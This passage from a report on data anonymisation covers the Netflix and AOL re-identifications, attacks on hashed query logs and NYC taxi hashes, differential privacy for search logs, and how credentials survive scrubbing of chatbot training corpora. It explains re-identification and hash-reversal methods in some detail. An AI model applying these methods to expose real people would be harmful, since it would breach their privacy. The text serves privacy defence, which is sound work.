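The editor was right that the IMDb test can't show how many subscribers were at risk. Narayanan and Shmatikov call it a proof of concept and warn against drawing any percentage from it. Dividing their two matches by the 480,189 subscribers in the file would be misleading, because they tried to match only about 50 people. Even if all 50 had been Netflix subscribers, only about six would have been in the file on average. Two matches out of six would be a high rate, but nobody knows how many of the 50 were in the file, and it could have been any number from two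 up.

The researchers also could not confirm the two matches. Thelma Arnold told the reporters that the searches were hers, but nobody asked the two IMDb users. The matches are inferred from leads of 28 and 15, which are so far above the 1.5 that the algorithm required in the other tests that coincidence is a poor explanation.

The IMDb test shows that a real public profile, even with gaps and errors, can be enough to find someone's private record. The 99% figure applies to subscribers about whom somebody knows eight ratings with approximate dates, and nobody measured how many subscribers that was. That share hardly matters when the attacker is a boss or former partner interested in one person.

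One of the two IMDb users had also rated films about politics, religion and gay life on Netflix, which an outsider couldn't have learned from the public profile. In the earlier version, the researchers guessed freely at the person's politics and even wondered about the person's size because of a low rating for *Super Size Me*, a documentary about fast food. The final version leaves out the remark about size and adds that nobody should draw conclusions from film preferences alone. As with Arnold's searches about her friends' illnesses, the data could suggest false things about a correctly identified person.

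A subscriber who learned of a match could do little about it, because they couldn't change which films they had rated in 2004 the way they could change a leaked password. Narayanan and Shmatikov add that if the subscriber later opened an account under a false name and mentioned a few of the same films there, anyone with the Netflix file could connect the new name to the old one.

### The ratings that Netflix held back

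For about 2.8 million ratings, Netflix published the subscriber, the film and the date but withheld the stars. It did this because the contest was to predict them, not to protect privacy. This part of the file is closer to credential scrubbing than the rest, because the sensitive value itself was missing.

Contestants could recover the missing stars partly by prediction. Cinematch's error on the test ratings was 0.9525 stars, measured as the square root of the average squared error, and the prize required 0.8572 or less. A seven-person team won it in 2009. Predictions with an error of that size are useful on a five-star scale, but they often give the wrong number of stars. Prediction worked because a rating has only five possible values, or at most 2.3 bits, and a person's other ratings help predict it. Nobody could predict a random 190-bit API key this way.

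Narayanan and Shmatikov pointed out that a contestant could also obtain subscribers' real ratings, from public websites or from the subscribers themselves, match them to the file, and look up the answers they were supposed to predict. Many people were happy to share their ratings, and a browser add-on for exporting them already existed. The researchers estimated that a contestant with the true ratings of about 1.14% of subscribers, or some 5,500 people, could cut the error by 1%, roughly the gap between first and twentieth place in November 2007.

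An attacker could also recover a redacted credential from a copy. Someone who matched a scrubbed chat to its author and had a leaked configuration file from that author's project might work out which key the placeholder had replaced. Chats are harder to match than ratings because they aren't tables of films and dates, although language models have since made matching them easier. The attacker would still need the copy, whereas re-identification alone revealed the IMDb user's private ratings because Netflix had published them.

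### The lawsuit and the second contest

In *An open letter to Netflix* (2010), Narayanan and Shmatikov write that they had a first draft of their de-anonymization paper ready two weeks after Netflix released the ratings. They recall that Netflix called their claims "absolutely without merit". The contest ran for almost three more years, and in August 2009 Netflix announced another contest.

The dataset planned for a second contest would have been easier to attack. *Netflix's Impending (But Still Avoidable) Multi-Million Dollar Privacy Blunder*, a post by the law professor Paul Ohm on Princeton CITP's blog, quotes a news report that Netflix planned to include customers' ages, genders and ZIP codes along with their film choices. Ohm did not blame Netflix for the first release, but he called the second contest irresponsible and urged the company to cancel it.

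The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which had received the complaints about AOL, contacted Netflix in October 2009. On 17 December, customers sued in a federal court in California on behalf of about 500,000 subscribers, according to Bloomberg Law's *Consumers Allege Netflix Failed to Protect ‘Anonymized’ Data, Violated Privacy Policies* (2010). One plaintiff, a lesbian mother from Ohio, sued as Jane Doe because she did not want the public to know about her interest in gay and lesbian films. Courthouse News Service's *Class Accuses Netflix of Willful Data Breach* reports that the plaintiffs relied partly on the Video Privacy Protection Act, a 1988 law that restricts the disclosure of identifiable rental records. They asked for at least $2,500 per person, or about $1.2 billion for everyone in the file, and for an order stopping the second contest.

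Netflix settled, so no court decided whether a file without names could break that law. Netflix cancelled the contest on 12 March 2010. Hunt (2010), the company's chief product officer, mentioned the FTC's questions and the lawsuit in a blog post, *Netflix Prize Update*. Lohr (2010), in *Netflix Cancels Contest Plans and Settles Suit*, quotes Hunt as saying the agreements put "certain parameters" on Netflix's use of its data in future research.

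The FTC closed its investigation the same day. Mithal (2010), an official in the agency's privacy division, wrote in the closing letter that Netflix had promised to give any future dataset only to researchers who signed a contract limiting its use, and to add safeguards against re-identification. The agency did not decide whether Netflix had broken the law.

Neither agreement could undo the release of the first dataset. Netflix's contest rules had forbidden contestants to share the data, but thousands of people had downloaded it, and a file-sharing site still lists the *Netflix Prize Data Set* (Netflix, 2009) as a download of about 700 megabytes.

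## From 2007: hashing, grouping and noise as safer ways to release data

Copies of the AOL file kept circulating, but search companies became wary of publishing another, and from 2007 researchers proposed ways to make logs safe before release. AOL had made one attempt to redact the content itself, by cutting the web addresses people clicked down to their domains. In *User 4XXXXX9*, Adar reran the queries of 5,546 AOL users on Google and MSN and looked in the results for pages from the domain each user had clicked. This recovered over 70% of the full addresses, about 1.4 million, although some may be wrong because search results change. AOL had left the query, the domain and the position of the result in the file, and together these were usually enough to work out the full address.

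### Replacing words with hashes

A hash function turns any string into a fixed-length code. The same string always gives the same code, and calculating the string from the code is impractical. If AOL had replaced every word with its hash, researchers could still have studied how people repeat and reword their queries without reading them.

In *On Anonymizing Query Logs via Token-based Hashing*, Kumar, Novak and colleagues (2007), a team of four at Yahoo, tested whether someone could undo this hashing. They assumed that the attacker has a second search log in plain words, such as AOL's. Looking at which words people typed together worked. Matching the most common hash to the most common word, the next hash to the next word, and so on failed, because words change places in the ranking from one log to another.

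The attack starts with a rough guess for every hash, based on five statistics such as how often the hash appears and how often it is the whole query. It then improves the guesses by measuring the distance between each hash h and each word w:

$$d(h,w) = \sum_{h'} \left|\,c(h,h') - c(w,\mu(h'))\,\right|$$

Here c(h, h′) is the share of h's pairings that are with h′, and μ(h′) is the attacker's current guess for the word behind h′. Suppose the attacker has already guessed "new" and "times", and an unknown hash has 60% of its pairings with "new" and 10% with "times". In the plain log, "york" has 58% and 11%, a distance of 0.03 over those two words, while "orleans" has 70% and 0%, a distance of 0.20. The attacker picks "york", which helps to identify the other words paired with it. The algorithm accepts the closest pairs first, updates the guesses and repeats.

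Kumar and colleagues tried this on two Yahoo logs of more than three million queries each, recorded a week apart.

| Most common words covered | Hashes matched to the right word |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 99% |
| 2,000 | 96% |
| 4,000 | 92% |
| 8,000 | 83% |
| 16,000 | 68% |

The percentages leave out words that were in only one of the two lists. The plain log also doesn't have to be recent. In a separate test with logs two months apart, the attack still matched 77% of the 1,000 most common words.

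The attack also recovered names. Searches for Tom Cruise reveal the hash for "Tom", which appears in the names of people who aren't famous. Using only the 1,000 most common words, the researchers counted 83 search sessions with both an obscure person's name and a place, and 14 with such a name and a word like "cancer" or "pregnancy". These numbers are small, and they are based on the assumption that the attack would work as well on that log as on the test logs.

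The attack can recover only words that are in the plain log and people type alongside other words. Kumar and colleagues note that it would seldom recover strings of digits, such as street numbers. A random API key would be safer still, because no other log is likely to contain it. But a password that is also an ordinary word would not be safe, because "sunshine" has the same hash whether someone types it as a password or in a search for holidays.

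### New York's taxi numbers

An attacker who can list every possible value doesn't need a second log. In response to a freedom of information request, New York City's taxi commission released records of more than 173 million trips, with a hash in place of each driver's licence number and each cab's number. Vijay Pandurangan, a software engineer, looked into a driver who appeared to be doing an implausible amount of business. The driver's code was the hash of the character 0, probably a data error, and this showed that the commission had used MD5, a well-known hash function, with nothing secret added.

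Licence numbers have six or seven digits in a set pattern, so there are about 3 million possible licence numbers, along with about 19 million possible cab numbers. Pandurangan hashed all 22 million in under two minutes and looked up each code in the resulting list. Converting the whole file back to the original numbers took less than an hour on about ten computers. Public records connect licence numbers to drivers' names, so anyone could have estimated what a driver earned or where they lived.

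Hashing a value does not make it harder to guess. The 22 million possible numbers have 24.4 bits of entropy both before and after hashing. At Pandurangan's speed, a computer could try every four-digit code in about a twentieth of a second and every password of eight lower-case letters in about 13 days. Specialised hardware is much faster, but neither could ever try every possible 190-bit API key.

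Pandurangan suggested replacing each number with a random one, or encrypting it with a secret key. Either would have stopped this attack. But each driver would still have had one code throughout the file, as researchers wanted, and readers pointed out that the Netflix algorithm could then match trips to people. Somebody who had noted the times and places of a few rides with one driver could find that driver's other trips. The commission stopped publishing the identifiers after 2014. According to NYU Wagner's *NYC Taxi and Limousine Commission Hackathon* (2016), this made the data less useful.

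### Making records look alike

Grouping leaves values readable but makes them less precise. A table is k-anonymous if every record is identical to at least k − 1 others in the columns an outsider might know. The idea followed a famous re-identification from the 1990s, which El Emam, Jonker and colleagues (2011) describe in *A Systematic Review of Re-Identification Attacks on Health Data*. A researcher found the governor of Massachusetts in the hospital claims of 135,000 patients by comparing dates of birth, ZIP codes and genders with a $20 voter list. If the file had given only the decade of birth and the first digits of the ZIP code, the governor's record would probably have looked like many others.

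That works for three columns, but with many more, people soon become unique even if each column is vague. Twenty yes-or-no facts have 1,048,576 possible combinations, more than the 657,426 user IDs in the AOL file. If each fact split the users evenly and independently, most users would have a unique combination. A search history or a film record has hundreds of such facts.

Making these records identical would destroy much of what they contain. For most Netflix subscribers, matching their record to even the closest one of the same length would mean deleting at least a third of the ratings in both, and larger groups would lose more. Kumar and colleagues write that it is impractical to make a user's whole search history the same as k − 1 others, and that it isn't clear which parts of a search session should count as columns.

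They also objected that a group's records can reveal a secret that all its members share. If a file shows that someone among a hundred people searched for methods of suicide, it already reveals too much about each of them. Computer scientists later produced k-anonymous versions of the AOL log by clustering similar users and replacing their words with more general ones, but general words are less useful for studying how people phrase searches.

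### Publishing only what many people typed

Another approach is to drop the rare queries. In the AOL log, 90% of distinct queries occurred only once. Deleting them would leave 46% of the log, according to Adar, and would remove every apparent Social Security number and card number. Adar had counted 651 Social Security numbers and 92 card numbers, more than the analysts found in 2006. Deleting these queries would also have protected Thelma Arnold fairly well. Only 84 of her 224 distinct queries would remain, and none would mention the other Arnolds or the town of Lilburn. The best remaining clue would be a search for the humane society of Gwinnett County, which had 588,000 residents. That search would also be removed if the publisher dropped queries that occurred twice.

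Adar proposed doing this with cryptography, so that the company would not need to keep a readable log while counting how many people typed each query. The system would encrypt each query and store one share of the decryption key each time a different person typed it. Decrypting the query would require t shares, so it would stay unreadable until t people had typed it.

However, attackers can get around a fixed threshold by typing queries themselves. Suppose a company publishes every query that at least 50 people have typed. An attacker who suspects that a colleague once searched for a particular password can type it from 49 accounts before the release. If the password then appears in the published file, somebody else must have typed it. *Publishing Search Logs* (2009) calls such methods vulnerable to active attacks, in which attackers add entries of their own. It also found that the strictest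 form of differential privacy, with δ at zero, leaves nothing useful to publish.

In the same year, Korolova, Kenthapadi and colleagues, in *Releasing Search Queries and Clicks Privately*, gave a method that satisfies the looser (ε, δ) definition:

1. Keep only the first d queries from each user, so that nobody can have a large effect on the counts.
2. Count how often each query occurs, add random noise, and publish the query only if the result is above a threshold K.
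3. Publish a new noisy count for each of those queries, along with noisy counts of the clicks on its top ten results.

The noise in the second step comes from a Laplace distribution, which is symmetrical around zero and has a scale b that sets its typical size. The privacy settings determine both numbers:

$$K = d\left(1 - \frac{\ln(2\delta/d)}{\varepsilon}\right), \qquad b = \frac{d}{\varepsilon}$$

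With d = 20, ε = 2.3 and δ = 0.00001, K is 140 and b is about 8.7. The method almost always publishes a query that occurs more than 170 times and almost never one that occurs fewer than 110. A password that one person typed once would be published only if the noise added at least 139 to its count, which has a chance of about one in 18 million. The attacker with 49 accounts learns very little, because one more person's searches hardly change the chance that the query appears.

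The method removes most of the log. When Korolova and colleagues tested it on a week of queries from a major search engine, it kept at most about 0.75% of the distinct queries. Those were the popular ones, so they made up 10% to 35% of all searches, depending on d. The output also has no user numbers or sessions, so it shows that many people searched for something and what they clicked, but not what any of them searched for next. A company could not fine-tune a chatbot on the equivalent for conversations, since few people type the same conversation.

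The method protects individuals, not groups. If 200 employees of one firm searched for a shared password, it would publish the password. The guarantee also depends heavily on ε. In a 2019 look back at their Netflix work, Narayanan and Shmatikov criticized Apple's use of differential privacy as "differential privacy theater" because its ε was 16 per day, where scholars usually accept about 1. The risk grows as e to the power ε, so Apple's guarantee was over three million times weaker.

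### What the failures prove

After the AOL and Netflix re-identifications, Paul Ohm, a law professor who had urged Netflix to cancel its second contest, warned that someone could link different companies' files into a "database of ruin" containing secrets about everybody. Narayanan and Shmatikov concluded that publishers should have to show that nobody can link their data to individuals, rather than privacy advocates having to show that somebody can. They argued that attacks only get better, and by 2019 researchers had re-identified people from location records, card payments, writing style and source code. Narayanan and Shmatikov acknowledged that removing names has some value inside a company, alongside access controls and audits, because employees are then less tempted to look up people they know.

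On the other side, the law professor Jane Yakowitz argued that attacks on real research data are rare and that exaggerated fears would deprive society of useful research. Ann Cavoukian, then Ontario's privacy commissioner, and Khaled El Emam, who studied health data at the University of Ottawa, defended anonymisation as a strong tool in *Dispelling the Myths Surrounding De-identification* (2011).

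El Emam and colleagues screened about 1,500 articles for a review published the same year and found 14 attacks in which someone had re-identified people. On average the attackers identified 26% of the records, or 34% in health data. But 11 of the 14 attacks were demonstrations by researchers, and the publisher had prepared the data to an existing standard in only two. In one of those two, which was on health data, the researchers correctly identified 2 of 15,000 people, or 0.013%. El Emam and colleagues concluded that the high average mostly reflected small studies of badly prepared data, and that the evidence was not enough to determine how well de-identification works.

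The 26% figure is not very informative, as its margin of error (5% to 48%) suggests. AOL counts as 1 of 657,000, although the reporters stopped after finding one person, and Netflix counts as 2 of 50, although most of those 50 were probably never in the file. The 0.013% is a better measurement, but it comes from one study. That study used *Safe Harbor*, a US health privacy standard that requires the publisher to remove 18 kinds of detail, including names, most of the ZIP code and all dates except the year. El Emam and colleagues point out that the Netflix file would have failed this standard because it had dates. But Narayanan and Shmatikov's algorithm usually worked without dates if the attacker knew enough of the less popular films a subscriber had rated. Removing the listed details works when outsiders are likely to know only those details, which is truer of hospital records than of films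 or conversations.

Medical researchers still rely on the 0.013% figure. *What is the patient re-identification risk from using de-identified clinical free text* cites it in support of sharing doctors' notes in secure settings, but also notes that none of the health attacks in the review involved clinical text. Even if the rate held for chats, about 390 people in a corpus of three million would be re-identified. Henriksen-Bulmer and Jeary's review, *Re-Identification Attacks*, is less reassuring and calls the growing number of successful attacks worrying.

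El Emam also had a financial interest in the answer. *Correction* (El Emam, Jonker and colleagues, 2015) added to the review's disclosures that he had founded Privacy Analytics, a de-identification company. This doesn't make the numbers wrong, and others can check the 14 attacks the review lists.

### Logs that governments order companies to share

Regulators have since had to choose a method. The EU's Digital Markets Act, a 2022 law on the largest online platforms, requires Google to share search data with competing search engines and to anonymise any personal data in it. *Searches with words used by under 50 people won't reach Google rivals* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Google first offered a dataset in March 2024 and hardly anyone wanted it. By one outside estimate, the dataset left out more than 99% of distinct queries, close to the share that Korolova and colleagues' method removed.

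| Method | Distinct queries kept | Share of all searches kept |
|---|---|---|
| AOL log without queries that occur once (Adar) | 10% | 46% |
| AOL log without queries that occur three times or fewer (Adar) | 3% | 31% |
| Noisy threshold on a week of searches (Korolova and colleagues) | At most 0.75% | 10% to 35% |
| Google's 2024 dataset for EU rivals (estimate in Rijo) | Under 1% | About 58% |

The logs differ, so the rows are only roughly comparable. But every method that drops rare queries loses most of the variety in the log, and small search engines lack that variety. About 15% of the queries Google receives each day are new to it. Damien Desfontaines, a privacy engineer who advised the European Commission, called Google's dataset "all but useless" for improving a search engine and thought the company could have done much better.

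The European Commission adopted its own rules on 16 July 2026, according to its *Alphabet specification proceedings*. Google must remove the searcher's identity, drop searches that are very long or contain a word that fewer than 50 people used, and make details less specific until at least 1,000 signed-in users share the same region, device type and language. Buyers, who can include providers of AI chatbots with search functions, must pass audits and may not use the data for advertising.

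The test applies to each word, so a new combination of common words can pass, which keeps far more of the useful queries. The test should also remove random API keys and most identity numbers, since few people would have typed the same one, but a password made of four ordinary words would pass.

The European Data Protection Board, which coordinates the EU's privacy regulators, gave the plan limited support. In a letter to the Commission, its chair Talus (2026) noted that the anonymisation covers only the person searching, so privacy law still applies to the data of anyone else named in a query. Talus added that the measures might not count as anonymisation in other circumstances. Rijo (2026) reports in *EDPB's Google search data letter clashes with its own guidance, lawyer says* that the board called the click data highly unique but accepted a method that relies partly on contracts with the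 buyers. The rules therefore don't meet Narayanan and Shmatikov's standard of showing that nobody can link the data.

Google has appealed, saying the order makes it share private searches "without sufficient anonymization", as Schwartz (2026) reports in *Google Appeals European Commission's DMA Requirement To Share Search History Data*. Google also has an obvious commercial reason to object. Its rival DuckDuckGo complains that the buyers face outside audits but nobody outside Google checks the filter figures it reports, according to Rijo (2026) in *Google faces no external audit on EU search data, DuckDuckGo says*. Licensing starts in January 2027, so outside researchers can't yet test a real release.

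US courts have ordered sharing as well. In September 2025 a federal judge told Google to give some search data to qualified competitors, with privacy safeguards, as a remedy for its search monopoly. Two months later, in the *New York Times*'s copyright case against OpenAI, a magistrate judge ordered the company to hand over 20 million ChatGPT conversations after removing identifying details, and a district judge upheld the order in January 2026. These conversations are much closer to a fine-tuning corpus than search queries. The court relied both on the removal of identifiers and on a protective order that limits who may read the conversations. This restriction also prevents outside researchers from testing how well the removal worked.

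### Placeholders that keep the links

A developer who scrubs credentials from chats has to choose what to replace them with, and some choices repeat the taxi commission's mistake. A script may use two different keys, and a model that trains on it has to be able to distinguish them. One solution is to replace every occurrence of a key with its hash or with the same numbered tag, such as API_KEY_4071.

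Replacing a key with a consistent tag hides the key but marks every conversation that contained it. If a user pasted one key into five chats, the tag links those chats even if the company has removed all usernames, just as AOL's user numbers linked each person's searches. The tag can also link different people, because colleagues often share a key. A reader who identifies one of them learns who else was probably working on the same system.

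A plain hash is worse than a numbered tag because outsiders can calculate it. Narayanan and Shmatikov describe a market in which companies link their customer files through hashed email addresses and phone numbers, which match because everyone gets the same hash from the same address. Similarly, someone who finds an API key and its owner's name in a public leak could hash the key, search the scrubbed corpus for the result, and read that person's conversations. Revoking the key would not prevent this, since the hash would still match.

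Numbered tags can let a reader recover a key in chats where the scrubber removed it. If the scrubber replaces a key with the same tag in four chats but misses it in a fifth, the surrounding text may show that the tag stands for that key.

Developers can avoid most of this by restarting the numbering in each conversation. KEY_1 and KEY_2 still distinguish the two keys in a script, so the model can learn what it needs from the script. But KEY_1 in one chat is unrelated to KEY_1 in another, so a reader of the corpus can no longer use the placeholders to link one person's chats.

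## Since 2023: credentials in chat logs, and what scrubbing misses

A well-chosen placeholder protects only the credentials that a detector finds. The number left in the transcripts depends on how often people paste credentials into chats and on the detector's recall. Figures now exist for both, but most of the recall figures come from code files or made-up text rather than real conversations.

### How often people paste credentials

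The largest count is in the *Cybersecurity AI (CAI) Dataset*. Alias Robotics, the Spanish company behind the CAI security agent, recorded 230,935 sessions between March 2025 and May 2026. Its scanner found at least one pasted credential in 1,059 of them (0.46%), excluding 115 sessions where the only matches looked like placeholders.

| Type of credential | Different values | Sessions | Usernames |
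|---|---|---|---|
| JSON web tokens | 322 | 572 | 104 |
| OpenAI project keys | 232 | 256 | 112 |
| Google API keys | 97 | 112 | 38 |
| Amazon Web Services access keys | 34 | 37 | 8 |
| GitHub personal access tokens | 12 | 17 | 4 |

The scanner also found Anthropic keys under 19 usernames, older OpenAI keys under 17, private keys under 14 and Slack tokens under one. Most of the JSON web tokens, which usually serve as session tokens, were inside web requests that users had captured with a security tool and pasted whole. Tokens like these often expire within hours or days, whereas an API key usually works until someone cancels it.

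The scanner did not count ordinary passwords, which have no standard form, so the 0.46% covers only keys and tokens. Alias Robotics shares parts of the dataset with partner organisations and customers, and recommends that they strip out API keys, tokens and email addresses. It also says its scan gives the same findings on the released data, so the shared copies apparently still contain the credentials.

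*WildCode Revisited* counts secrets in conversations from more ordinary users. It draws on WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations from April 2023 to May 2024, and covers the 82,843 in which the model wrote code. A search for strings that looked like API keys, including ones with labels such as "SECRET", flagged 1,380 conversations. Many of the matches were placeholders that ChatGPT had written for the user to fill in. A program discarded the likely placeholders, and the researchers read the remaining 209 conversations and found real secrets in 111.

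In 84 of the 111, the user had supplied the secret. Those 84 contained only 34 different keys, because some people had pasted the same prompt into several conversations. In the other 27, the secret apparently did not come from the user.

The 84 conversations are 0.10% of those with code, less than a quarter of the rate among Alias Robotics' users. They are 0.01% of all WildChat conversations, but the researchers did not search the roughly 755,000 without code, so the true share could be higher.

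The researchers describe WildChat as anonymised but don't list what its publishers removed. Either the publishers did not try to remove credentials or their filter missed at least 34 of them. A filter designed for names and phone numbers would miss API keys, so the publishers of SWE-chat ran a second tool to find them.

### How detectors recognise a secret

The simplest detectors search for credentials that have a known format. GitHub's personal access tokens, for example, start with "ghp_" and have a fixed length, so a short pattern can find them and will match almost nothing else. This method misses any kind of credential that no one has written a pattern for.

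Other detectors look for strings whose characters are unusually varied. They use the entropy formula from earlier, with p as the share of the string that each character makes up. A random 32-character key of letters and digits scores about 4.5 bits per character, while a placeholder made by repeating "1234567890" several times scores 3.3. A threshold of 4 would therefore flag the key and ignore the placeholder. It would also miss "Biscuit2019", a made-up example of the kind of password people choose, which also scores 3.3. Some harmless strings score above the threshold, including many of the checksums that programming tools use to verify downloads. Character variety is a poor guide to how hard a string is to guess, since even the alphabet typed in order scores 4.7.

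Detectors also need a way to recognise placeholders. *WildCode Revisited* trained a small program on 100,000 made-up strings, half imitating real keys and half imitating placeholders. The program used 43 features of each string, and the proportion of digits and the entropy mattered most. It correctly classified 99.71% of another 15,000 made-up strings. It did much worse on real conversations, where 98 of the 209 it classified as containing real secrets had none. The paper warns that results on made-up data may not carry over to real data. It describes reading only those 209 conversations, so the program may also have discarded some real secrets among the other 1,171.

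Trained taggers use the surrounding words as well as the string. *Model Card for OpenAI Privacy Filter* (de Bourcy, Ghalebikesabi and colleagues, 2026) describes OpenAI's tagger. For each token, the model estimates the probability of each of 33 labels. One label means that the token is not sensitive. The others combine eight categories, such as private addresses and secrets, with four positions: the beginning, middle or end of a sensitive string, or a string only one token long. A second step then picks the most probable valid sequence of labels. For example, a string can't end before it begins. Users can adjust this step to redact more text, which raises recall but lowers precision.

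A tagger can recognise "Biscuit2019" as a password if the user wrote "my password is" before it. This makes taggers the most promising way to find passwords, but they depend on such context.

### Recall and precision in tests

De Bourcy and colleagues tested Privacy Filter on CredData, a public set of code files in which reviewers had marked the real credentials. Recall was 96.5% and precision 75%, so about a quarter of what it flagged was not a secret. The model card also reports results on short made-up sentences, some of which gave a clue to the sensitive value.

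An outside test on CredData found lower recall. *ASIRF* (Priyadarshini and Ghanem, 2026) compared Privacy Filter with its own method, in which a language model identifies the type of text, looks up what counts as sensitive there, and extracts those details.

| Test of Privacy Filter | Tested by | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credentials in code files | De Bourcy and colleagues | 96.5% | 75% |
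| Credentials in code files | Priyadarshini and Ghanem | 86.1% | 81.1% |
| Made-up cybersecurity text | Priyadarshini and Ghanem | 53.0% | 72.7% |
| Secrets in short sentences, clue before the secret | De Bourcy and colleagues | 70.8% | 98.7% |
| Secrets in short sentences, clue after the secret | De Bourcy and colleagues | 41.6% | 100% |
| Secrets with no clue | De Bourcy and colleagues | 36.1% | 100% |

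A detector with 86.1% recall misses about four times as many credentials as one with 96.5%. Both teams had a reason to prefer their own result, and they scored partial matches differently. The 53% probably covers kinds of sensitive detail that OpenAI never trained Privacy Filter to flag, so it is not a recall figure for credentials.

Priyadarshini and Ghanem's own method found between 52% and 98.3% of the credentials in code files, depending on which language model they used and how. They wrote some of the definitions for the datasets in the test, which gave their method an advantage. The method is also slower, taking about five seconds per text with one typical model. At that speed, processing a million texts one at a time would take about 58 days.

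The results for short sentences are the most worrying for passwords. These sentences are artificial, and people who paste a secret into a real chat usually say something about it. But Privacy Filter missed 29% of secrets even with a clear clue immediately before them. Another evaluation, *OpenAI Privacy Filter* (2026), covered 32 datasets in 14 languages and found that the tool detects values with a more regular structure more easily. Email addresses were easiest, followed by phone numbers, account numbers, street addresses and names. By that logic, an API key should be much easier to detect than a password.

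Recall also depends on what the people who prepared the test counted as sensitive. Hsu and Berlin (2026), in *Broad and Efficient PII Detection with Unified Labels*, used a language model to relabel two public benchmarks of personal data under a single set of definitions. In one benchmark, the new labels left out most of the strings originally marked as passport, tax, credit card, driving licence and Social Security numbers. For example, one sentence reminded somebody to bring a string of letters and digits, which was labelled a passport number although nothing in the sentence suggested a passport. A detector that ignored this string would lose recall under the old labels but not under the new ones. Two other AI models reviewed samples of the disagreements and favoured the new labels 68% and 72% of the time.

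Before comparing recall, Hsu and Berlin also held every detector to the same maximum false-alarm rate on 100,000 real WildChat conversations. Limiting false alarms matters because credentials are rare. If 0.46% of a million conversations contain one and a detector wrongly flags 1% of the others, it produces almost 10,000 false alarms, more than twice the number of conversations with a real credential. Each false alarm may replace a harmless piece of code in the fine-tuning data with a placeholder, so a company can't keep raising recall without damaging that data. Hsu and Berlin's detector covers 12 kinds of identifier, none of them passwords or API keys, so their results don't give the missing recall figure for credentials in real chats.

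*RedacBench* (Jeon, Kim and Shin, 2026) tests language models on a harder task, redacting whatever a written policy calls sensitive, such as a company's investment plans. The benchmark contains 514 emails and essays and 8,053 statements that a reader could infer from them. After the models redact the texts, another model checks which statements a reader could still infer.

Masking words and phrases removed only 36% to 52% of the sensitive statements. The most thorough method had GPT-5-mini rewrite each text twice, which removed 80.9% of the sensitive statements but kept only 37.6% of the others. The texts came from students, from employees of the energy company Enron, and from Hillary Clinton's time as US secretary of state. The test covered facts, not credentials. A fact can be spread over several sentences, whereas an API key is one string that a tool can delete. Masking should therefore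 work much better on keys, but it would leave the facts around them.

### What detectors miss

Passwords are the most obvious gap. When an assistant asks for a database password and the user replies with only the password, a detector can use the question as a clue if it reads the whole conversation. If it reads each message separately, it doesn't have that clue, and in OpenAI's test, recall for secrets without a clue was 36%.

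The clue also has to be near the password. De Bourcy and colleagues tested conversations in which someone says that the word "marigold" will stand for an account number, and gives the number much later. Recall fell as the distance grew. In each of Privacy Filter's eight layers, a token can draw on at most 128 tokens on either side, so a clue more than 1,024 tokens (roughly 750 words) away can't affect the model's estimates for the secret. People often paste much longer files and error messages into coding assistants.

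Splitting a credential can hide it too. In OpenAI's tests, Privacy Filter's recall was 63% on sensitive values with odd spaces in them and 81% on those with line breaks. These figures cover all kinds of sensitive values, not only credentials. If a user pastes a key in two halves over two messages, a pattern that expects the full length will match neither half, and the second half won't have the opening characters that identify the issuer.

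Encoding hides credentials from pattern matching in a similar way. Some websites accept a username and password that the browser has converted into base64, a standard way of writing data as letters, digits and a few symbols. Anyone can decode the string to recover the password, but a detector searching for the original characters will miss them unless it decodes the string first. Such strings can appear in captured web requests like those in Alias Robotics' data.

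A connection string is a single line that tells a program how to reach a database. It often contains the username, password, server address and database name, separated only by punctuation. Removing the whole line protects the password, but a tool that tries to remove only the password may leave part of it if it misjudges where the password starts or ends. De Bourcy and colleagues report that Privacy Filter misses secrets split across surrounding punctuation or code, as well as new formats and tokens that only one project uses. On code files, its combined score for precision and recall was 84% when they counted individual tokens of text, but 62% when it had to mark each credential's exact boundaries. A leftover fragment helps an attacker more when fewer possibilities remain for the rest.

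One credential can also appear many times. In Alias Robotics' data, a single GitHub token appears 1,023 times in three sessions by one user. A detector that caught 99.9% of the copies would still leave about one. The best remedy is to delete every identical string in the corpus once the detector finds a credential. This misses any copy that the assistant split or encoded while rewriting a script. Copies in the assistant's replies matter most for training because the replies are the target text.

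Credentials can also appear outside the user's and assistant's messages. Alias Robotics found API keys in web pages that its agent had opened. Those keys could belong to people who never used the agent. Panfilov, Schmotz and colleagues (2026), in *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs*, found 182 credentials in the hidden reasoning attached to transcripts that developers had published.

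Companies also summarise chats to see what people use chatbots for, and a summary can copy whatever is in a transcript. In *CanaryBench*, Mehta (2026) planted made-up email addresses, phone numbers and other strings in 3,000 artificial conversations and summarised them in groups by topic. When the summaries quoted examples, 50 of the 52 groups that contained planted strings leaked at least one. Removing strings that matched certain patterns, and publishing only groups of at least 25 conversations, reduced the leaks to zero. But this was an easy test, because the patterns included ones for the planted strings themselves. Mehta notes that patterns miss identifying details that people describe in their own words.

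### How many credentials remain

If 0.46% of conversations contain a credential, about 4,600 in every million do. A detector with 95% recall would miss credentials in about 230 of those, and one with 99% recall would miss them in about 46.

| Rate taken from | Conversations with a credential, per million | Left at 86.1% recall | Left at 95% recall | Left at 99% recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alias Robotics' users (0.46%) | 4,600 | 640 | 230 | 46 |
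| WildChat conversations with code (0.10%) | 1,000 | 140 | 50 | 10 |

The calculation assumes that a detector catches either every credential in a conversation or none, and that the credentials researchers counted are typical of all credentials. They are not typical, because Alias Robotics found its 1,059 sessions by searching for known formats. A company that used the same patterns would catch nearly all of those credentials. Most of what remained would be plain passwords, unfamiliar tokens and altered keys, which the 0.46% does not include. The number left behind could therefore be higher than the table suggests, and nobody has a good estimate of it.

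The rate for ordinary users could be higher or lower than either figure. Alias Robotics' users are mostly people who test or attack computer systems, and they routinely handle keys. Some of the credentials may belong to practice systems or to the targets of an attack. Their sessions also average 113 prompts, compared with about 2.5 in a WildChat conversation. Per prompt, credentials may have been about ten times more common in WildChat's conversations with code, although those conversations may have been longer than the WildChat average.

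Most people seldom ask a chatbot about code, so they have less reason to paste an API key. But they do have passwords, and some AOL customers typed theirs into a search box. When WildChat's conversations ended in May 2024, programmers usually copied text into the chat by hand. Agents now open files themselves, so a configuration file containing keys can enter a transcript without anyone pasting it.

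### People who read the filtered chats

A missed credential can reach a person before a company trains any model on it. In September 2026, *Inside ‘Project Lily’* (Cox, 2026) reported that OpenAI was hiring hundreds of contractors to read real ChatGPT conversations and rate the replies. Cox based the report on leaked internal documents and real prompts, some of which contained sensitive personal information. OpenAI said it tries to remove personal information before contractors see a conversation, but acknowledged that sensitive details can still get through.

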